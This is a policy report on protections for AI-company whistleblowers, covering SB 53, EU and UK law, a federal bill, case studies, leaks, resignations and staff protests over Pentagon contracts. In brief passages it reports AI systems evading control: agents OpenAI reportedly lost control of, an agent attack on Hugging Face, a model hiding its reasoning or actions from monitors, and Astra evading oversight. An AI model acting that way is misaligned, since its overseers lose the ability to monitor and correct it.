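Rules for evaluators should not require permission to contact a regulator or the board. Otherwise the company could use them to block the channels that people need most when they no longer trust their managers.

Clear rules can still be too strict. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research, one of its new evaluators. Under these terms, employees who are not on an approved list can approach the evaluators, but the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. These rules remove much of the uncertainty that Korbak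 complained about, but an engineer who thinks her managers ignored a warning would have to let the company know that she wanted to talk about it.

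## What does whistleblower law protect?

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for making certain reports, and it can cancel contract terms that would prevent those reports. Most of these laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the dangers people fear from frontier AI can arise without anyone breaking the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a tester who finds that a model, after a little manipulation, can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company breaks no rule by releasing the model, a law that covers only reports of illegal acts won't protect the tester if they tell the government.

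The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has passed separate statutes for industries such as railways and food, and some of them protect reports of dangers as well as violations. For instance, Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that railway workers are protected when they report a hazardous safety condition. There is no such statute for AI, so AI workers depend mainly on state law.

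### California's two laws

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), protects employees who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about something they have reasonable cause to believe violates a law or regulation. It also bars employers from punishing employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and may recover attorney's fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 in addition to other remedies.

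The law still lets employers enforce rules that protect trade secrets, which might include many technical details at an AI company. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act partly makes up for this. Since 2016, it has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither statute protects someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

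The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) filled part of this gap when it took effect in January 2026. It protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so section 1102.5 protects any of their employees in California who report a breach of those frameworks.

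The protection for reporting dangers that break no law applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing deaths after its developer loses control of it. An engineer who designs training runs may not qualify, even though she might be the first to notice a problem. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, a scope the Institute for Law & AI considered close to ideal.

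The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from one of the causes SB 53 lists, such as a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control. The Institute for Law & AI noted of the draft that a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives would probably fall outside the list. An OpenAI engineer who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face exactly as it happened would also have struggled to meet the harm threshold, since nothing published so far suggests damage near $1 billion. She could still have argued that agents capable of that attack might do something far worse.

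Employees who do qualify get strong legal protection. If they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the case ends, and it must consider whether the dismissal might deter other employees from speaking up. The law also bans contracts that would prevent these reports. An earlier draft covered only rules, regulations and policies, which the Institute for Law & AI thought would miss many individual confidentiality agreements.

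Large developers must give the same employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The company must update that person every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The law therefore requires a route to the board for these reports, which OpenAI's written policy does not include.

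From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual document for the legislature and governor with anonymised information about the reports his office receives. This could provide the first official evidence of how often employees of frontier AI companies use the law.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers almost anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Member states apply it through their own laws. A worker can report to the company or go straight to the authorities. She can go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. If her employer treats her worse after she reports, it has to prove that it had another reason.

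The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, had opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025. For about eight months, people who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act could not be sure of the directive's protection, which applied only if the breach also fell under another area it covered, such as product safety.

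Protection under the directive depends on a breach of law, but that matters less in Europe than in California. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A training run that is dangerous enough may therefore breach the Act, even if no rule mentions the particular danger. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while complying with its wording.

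British law comes closest to directly covering dangers that break no law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, as well as a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. She must reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest. Section 43J cancels any term in an agreement with her employer that would stop such a report.

The Act protects a worker who tells her employer, a lawyer or a regulator that the government has designated for the subject. It also protects reports to other people, including journalists, but only if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and is behaving reasonably in the circumstances. She must usually also have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. This last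 requirement does not apply if the problem is exceptionally serious. An employment tribunal can award compensation without an upper limit.

### The securities complaint against OpenAI

US securities law protects people who report that a company has deceived investors. It would not normally cover a report about a dangerous model, but it limits the contracts that companies can ask employees to sign. Under a rule of the SEC, the US securities regulator, no one may impede a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

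In July 2024, the *Washington Post* published a letter in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. They said its agreements banned disparagement without exempting reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower rewards. They asked the SEC to collect all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

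The SEC is not known to have taken any action against OpenAI over the letter. The complaint was plausible because the rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. If Anthropic misled investors about a safety test, the Act would protect an employee who reported the false statement, but not one who reported only the danger the test had revealed.

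| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, attorney's fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier AI employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, even lawful ones; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Early court orders, attorney's fees, heavy burden of proof on the company |
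| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public under certain conditions | Compensation and temporary relief under national law |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or safety | The employer, lawyers, designated regulators; others under stricter conditions | Uncapped compensation; cancellation of contract terms |
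| US securities law | Staff of listed companies; anyone who reports to the SEC | Suspected securities violations | The SEC; for staff of listed companies, also managers, other federal agencies and Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, possible rewards |

### An engineer with a lawful concern

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier AI company in San Francisco thinks a training run is unsafe because the model may learn to hide its actions from the company's monitors. The run breaks no law and follows the company's safety framework.

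Suppose an employee warns her manager about a dangerous AI model before telling anyone else. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code doesn't protect her, because she isn't reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 protects her if her job includes managing catastrophic risks and she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic. If her job is to maintain the computers that the model trains on, the company can probably fire her for the same warning.

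Her next step would be to go to a regulator. SB 53 protects her on the same conditions if she reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Its list of protected recipients does not include California's Office of Emergency Services, though she might reasonably report there because companies send that office their own risk assessments. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, but only about violations.

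She then tells an outside evaluator such as METR. Neither California law lists evaluators, even though they may understand the problem better than any official she could reach. If her company asked her to brief the evaluator, she is only doing her job. But if managers later decide she said too much, these laws give her little protection. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could face the same difficulty over their contact with outsiders.

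If she tells a reporter, none of the American laws in the table protects her. The company can fire her and may be able to sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If she reveals a trade secret, she could face criminal charges.

A colleague who did the same in London would have better protection. If he reasonably believed that the run was likely to endanger people, the law would protect his report to a manager. Telling a regulator would be harder, because Britain has no single AI regulator and he would have to find a designated body responsible for that danger. He could tell the evaluator if the company's own procedure allowed it, since the law treats that as telling the employer. Otherwise, he would have to meet the same stricter conditions that apply to telling the reporter.

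In Paris, another colleague would need to argue that the run breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose. He could then tell his manager or the authorities, and later the press if they did nothing. The directive would not cover telling an evaluator privately unless the company had hired that evaluator to receive reports.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its sponsors include Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, according to the U.S. Congress's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would protect reports of AI-related violations of federal law and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger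 to the public, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The San Francisco engineer could therefore report her concern whatever her job was, without having to estimate whether the danger might kill 50 people. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, she could go to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and if the company retaliated, she could win back her job and twice her lost pay. The Labor Department would hear her case first, but she could move it to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The briefing *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* adds that she could share trade secrets with oversight bodies but not with the public, so the bill would not help her much with the reporter.

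The bill made little progress for more than a year. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

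In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that a single senator blocked a bill on data centres' energy costs that month, though the House had passed it by 417 votes to 3. Grassley's attempt also failed, and the original bill was still pending on November 5.

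Two days earlier, Democrats had won majorities in both chambers. Any bill the old Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Grassley will lose his chairmanship when the Democrats take over, but his bill has Democratic sponsors who could introduce it again. The defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to that bill. It also reports that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, which would give Congress more reason to want protected witnesses.

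### How wide should protection be?

Supporters of broader protection want to replace SB 53's catastrophe test with a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The federal government already uses this test for its own employees, and Illinois uses it for workers generally. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, favour Grassley's bill largely because it uses this test, but they think it doesn't address some of the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. They argue that an employee who sees a grave danger should be able to warn the government without first identifying a law the company has broken.

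The broader test would not protect every worried employee. Federal judges considered the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm in the case of Teresa Chambers, a US Park Police chief who lost her job after speaking publicly about understaffing. An engineer who has seen a model help to design a pathogen could probably satisfy a similar test, but one who expects models to escape human control within a decade might not, because experts disagree about the likelihood and timing.

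Another proposal was to protect employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks company policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would give companies a reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 partly has this problem, because a detailed safety framework gives employees more violations to report than a vague one. But SB 53 also separately protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, whatever the framework contains.

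Some limits on whistleblower protection are reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models could help criminals and hostile governments, and would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees. Employers might add that a vague standard could turn ordinary research disagreements into lawsuits, and that employees who expect to be fired for poor work could file reports to make dismissal harder.

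Most of these objections are about who receives the information, while supporters of broader protection mainly care about which dangers employees can report. A law could therefore protect reports about a wide range of dangers while restricting who can receive them. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government office or hotline, which would reassure companies about their secrets and give officials a procedure for acting on reports. The office would need staff who could tell a serious technical warning from a weak one, or employees would soon stop using it.

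### What 30 earlier whistleblowers can show

Such an office should suit the people who would use it, but there is little evidence about what makes employees of AI companies report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, instead studied 30 cases from other industries, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded dozens of details about each case from interviews and press reports, and gave a range where information was missing.

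At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, most of them mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, though a third also held a grudge and 27% had a financial motive. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

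Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They want it to:

- pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, with penalties high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable
- protect people against retaliation, and offer witness protection if someone threatens them with violence
- accept anonymous reports and guard the identities of those who make them
- have enough staff and money to investigate
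- publicise the programme, earn employees' trust and advise people who are unsure whether to report.

Retaliation and distrust both appear in cases from many kinds of organisation, which is good reason to take them seriously. But the cases can't show how common either is among whistleblowers in general, because all 30 people succeeded in reporting something and became well known, and retaliation may have helped to make some of them famous. Even in a perfectly representative sample, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

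The sample also leaves out people who kept quiet. If 40% of whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act, the share of silent colleagues with the same doubt might be much higher or about the same. Nobody can therefore tell from these cases how many more people would speak up if they trusted the authorities. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and try to reduce it by noting what was known about colleagues who did not report.

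The sample is probably most misleading about anonymity. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but anonymous people rarely appear on lists of famous names. AIWI's collection of AI and technology cases summarizes 16 anonymous cases at frontier AI companies from March 2025 to February 2026. That collection isn't representative either, but it suggests that many AI employees want to hide their names.

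The people in the sample had also mostly exposed wrongdoing, most often fraud or safety violations. Their cases reveal little about an engineer who thinks a lawful experiment is too dangerous, since she may find it harder to convince others, or even herself, that there is anything to report.

### Would rewards help?

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers any reward. Beri and Baker think an AI programme should pay at least as much as the SEC does, because AI employees may give up very lucrative careers. Only four people in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence of how well rewards work. Beri and Baker rely more on economic theory and on a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely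 to report wrongdoing.

Rewards could attract many false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that a false report does little harm to compliance if officials reject it. But officials might accept too many, and companies would then expect fines whether or not they obeyed the law. Rewards might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, but the experimental evidence is mixed.

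Even a generous share of the penalty would be a small reward under current AI law. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 at the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The False Claims Act might offer a much larger reward, because it lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. But it applies only if a company has defrauded the government, for instance by lying about a model it sold to the Pentagon.

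A share of the penalty also can't reward someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there is no penalty to share. The government would have to pay for such a report from public funds, and officials would have to decide how much to pay for preventing harm that might never have happened.

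## What do press reports, resignations and staff letters change?

American whistleblower law offers little protection to an employee who takes a safety concern to a reporter, but much of what outsiders know about frontier AI companies comes from people who did. Others resigned publicly or organised their colleagues. Companies have sometimes backed down within days and sometimes carried on as before.

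### How inside information gets out

Documents are the hardest evidence to dispute. OpenAI could hardly deny the terms of its exit agreement in May 2024, because *Vox* had the documents. When Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026, critics could argue about individual clauses.

Many other press reports rely on unnamed sources. In April 2026, The Information cited one when it reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. Readers could not check this, but on May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

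Press reports are often only partly confirmed. Five unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about poor security since before the launch of ChatGPT (NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). They said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". In October, the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge makes the five sources easier to believe, though one alleged spy doesn't prove that security was lax in general. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. It had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to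 security work in August, so the article didn't cause that change.

Lawsuits bring out facts that companies would not volunteer. Musk's suit revealed that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay, and according to California's complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. But lawyers look for what helps their case, which may not be what the public most needs to know.

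| What came out | Who revealed it | Confirmation | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threat to cancel departing employees' equity (2024) | Former employees and *Vox* | Company documents | Dropped the clause and promised not to cancel vested equity |
| Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India (2024) | Daniel Kokotajlo, in the *New York Times* | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Nothing that either company announced |
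| Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon (April 2026) | The Information, citing one unnamed person | Pentagon announcement | Nothing; Google kept the agreement |
| A technique in OpenAI's Astra model that hides some of its reasoning (September 2026) | The Information, citing one unnamed person | Partial; OpenAI said its use was limited | No announced change to the model; OpenAI began a leak investigation |
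| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | Politico | The full text, which Anthropic defended | Promised to revise several provisions |
| Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism (October 2026) | Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch | The *Washington Post* reviewed a contract | Promised not to enforce it against leavers; changed terms for new staff |

The companies gave way most readily when they had little to lose, though six cases are too few to establish a rule. OpenAI said it had never used the power it gave up. Google could let former researchers criticise it without losing anything it needed, but cancelling the Pentagon agreement would have meant losing a customer and probably the government's goodwill.

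### Four resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. He warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. CNN found that the letter referred to Anthropic only vaguely and gave no reason for his departure. The company thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. It had little else to answer because Sharma had not accused it of any particular act.

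Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and explained in the *New York Times* that she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she warned that OpenAI might now use what they had shared to manipulate them. Her complaint was about a specific product and set of data, so readers could judge it without inside knowledge. But it was mainly a warning about what advertising might lead to, and there is no public sign that OpenAI changed its plans because of it.

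Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind on June 9 over the Pentagon agreement and published by far the most detailed account of the four. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his 25-page proposal for contract terms that would have ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, then the division's chief executive, who passed it on to policy staff. Turner says relatively junior staff reviewed it and senior staff never replied. He learned from a group chat, late at night, that Google had signed the agreement.

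Turner's central accusation is that Google DeepMind broke its promises. Hassabis has said the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out military use of its technology. In 2018 the company pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google dropped its own ban on AI for weapons in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote, and Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Anyone can compare those public statements, but readers can't check the private conversations, and Turner himself warned in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that readers could not verify how he characterised people.

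Turner is least convincing about Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. He wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and guesses that Dean didn't, because he thinks a threat would have won at least some binding limits in the agreement. But Google might have refused those limits even if Dean had threatened to leave. Dean left in August to found a start-up, and Turner acknowledges that no public information links the departure to the Pentagon.

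Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 reached many more people. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views of his posts. Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said people at these companies privately feared that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

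Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about what employees there believed. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* quotes Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at the company, calling the posts "very worth reading". Each man either agreed that current models do not pose this danger or, like Coxon, wrote about future systems.

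The charge of irresponsibility remained general. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. He had worked there for only four months, which limited what he could have learned about how the company's leaders make decisions. He left with no shares, which vest after six months, so it is hard to accuse him of acting for money.

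The Wall Street Journal reports that Amodei and Altman both endorsed "pacing" AI research after Coxon resigned. He had resigned days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which he described as a shock. The attack, the report and his posts all came within two months, so nobody can say how much the executives would have conceded without him.

### From Project Maven to the Pentagon agreement

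In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compares this victory with the protests of 2026.

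Those protests began after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to refuse the same demands. Both companies later signed classified agreements.

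At OpenAI, the agreement led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The staff who protested therefore won a concession, though OpenAI kept the deal and customers had also put pressure on the company.

On April 27, more than 600 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified work. Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents were among them. The demand covered all classified work because Google's staff cannot see how the military uses a model on a classified network, so they could not check whether the military was respecting a narrower limit, such as a ban on autonomous weapons (News India Times' *Google Workers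 Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*).

Google signed the agreement within hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The agreement states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the contract also obliges Google to remove safeguards that hinder lawful uses. The letter eventually had about a thousand signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

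Several people then resigned. A Google director who left in June said that management had lost its "moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Liguori had stopped working the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holidays, and resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to what Google was already doing for the American and Israeli militaries. By early December Google had announced no change to the agreement.

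### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest letter of 2026 had a much friendlier reception. On July 28, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. A copy of the signatures saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that another 90 people soon signed and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

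Nearly a quarter of the original signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, even though their own executives had signed the statement. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

The letter was easy for companies to support because it required nothing immediate of them. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development, but did not ask their employers to delay a model or turn down a contract. They requested international coordination partly to answer the common objection that China would pull ahead if development slowed (Fortune, 2026). Even so, the letter helped later critics. When Coxon resigned six weeks afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive could not easily dismiss him as an alarmist, having already agreed in writing that the world needed a way to slow down.

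### Why staff opinion matters, and when it fails

Frontier AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. Wiblin, who wants more people to put pressure on these companies, argues that executives fear that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", because that would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. When a researcher leaves for a competitor, the old employer loses expertise and the rival gains it.

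Google had reason to worry about losing staff. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competitors by August, and that a new Gemini model was months late. Insiders told Fortune (2026) that the fight over defence contracts was one cause of low morale, but they also blamed the delays and the departures. It is therefore unclear how many people left Google because of the Pentagon agreement.

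The protesters had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues were unaware of the agreement, and some didn't know about the letter opposing it. Leaving was also a weaker threat because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told contractors to stop using its products, so Google's leaders could see what might happen if they refused too.

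The share of staff who take part also matters, because executives can ignore a petition from a small minority much more safely than a threat of mass resignation. Alphabet has roughly 190,000 employees, so a thousand signatures represent about 0.5% of its staff. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign if the board didn't bring Altman back, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

A few people may have more influence than a petition. Turner, who gathered more than 250 colleagues' signatures on an appeal to Dean, thought that Dean alone could have stopped the agreement (*Why I Left Google DeepMind*). He questions whether people who stay at a company to steer it can ever succeed if they could not obtain one binding limit on an issue this important to them. If they stay after the company crosses a line they pledged to defend, he argues, executives will learn to discount their next warning.

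This is a good argument about the Pentagon agreement, where the result is public. It is weaker as a general rule, because insiders may win smaller disputes that nobody outside hears about, and Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Resignations also leave fewer critics inside the company to sign the next letter or notice the next problem.

### What reporters get wrong

The Information's article about Astra is the best example of a disputed leak. It describes a technique known as recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing out any reasoning, so it can do more of its thinking without showing it. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old* points out that the technical claims came from one unnamed person and that the idea was not new.

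OpenAI's researchers complained that the article had caused undue alarm. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (Semafor). He worried that competitors would conclude that OpenAI had gained an advantage by hiding its model's reasoning, and would do the same. An inaccurate leak could make AI more dangerous in this way, even if the source meant to warn people.

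But the two sides partly agreed. OpenAI said it had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning readable, according to Fortune (2026), and The Information's source had said the same. The Next Web (2026) also notes that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The Information's article may have exaggerated the change, but outsiders had good reason to ask about it.

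When companies don't give details, journalists may guess at them. After OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaks, The Decoder suggested that they might have revealed Q*, a secret project on reasoning. Aschenbrenner later said his supposed leak was a document of safety ideas. The Decoder's guess was reasonable and labelled as a guess, but it linked both men to a leak they may have had nothing to do with.

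A leak can also harm people who had no part in it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after searching for The Information's source, and all three deny being that source. Reporters protect their sources, but they can't protect a source's colleague who is wrongly suspected, because clearing that person could help investigators find the real source.

Reporters also depend on companies for interviews and early briefings, and a reporter who loses that access may fall behind competitors. Some publishers have financial ties to OpenAI. Twelve days after the first story on the exit agreement, *Vox*'s parent company announced a deal to license its articles to OpenAI, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s owner has a similar deal. The *Journal* still investigated the three dismissals. It is much harder to see whether reporters avoid some stories to keep their access.

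### Campaign groups and OpenAI's subpoenas

Campaign groups help keep a single disclosure from being forgotten by connecting it to others and turning it into a demand. Not For Private Gain, for example, found Zico Kolter's remark about two delayed models in a trial transcript and asked OpenAI to explain it. Groups can also fail to act. Turner says the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI promised at a conference to poll its members on a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, but that neither the poll nor the statement appeared.

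In 2025, as part of OpenAI's defence against Musk's lawsuit, its lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home during dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time, and Calvin thought the company was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

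Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas were routine in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case, and OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was working with a competitor. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's explanation is plausible for Encode, since a company may reasonably ask whether a rival is behind an apparently independent opponent. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. It is also less plausible for The Midas Project, because the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said it had taken no part in the lawsuit. He said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

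Some OpenAI staff were uncomfortable with the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter the year before, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

A large company can afford a legal dispute far more easily than a nonprofit with a handful of staff. The demands for correspondence may do more lasting damage, because a former employee who contacts a campaign group in confidence now has to consider that OpenAI's lawyers might read the messages.

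## Can the public tell whether a safety commitment was kept?

Journalists and campaign groups can embarrass a company for breaking a promise, but first they have to show that it did. This is easy for some promises and nearly impossible for others. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Is the promised act specific enough that reasonable people would agree on whether the company did it?
- Can outsiders see the event that triggers the promise?
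- Who holds the evidence of what the company did next?
- What happens to the company if it breaks the promise?

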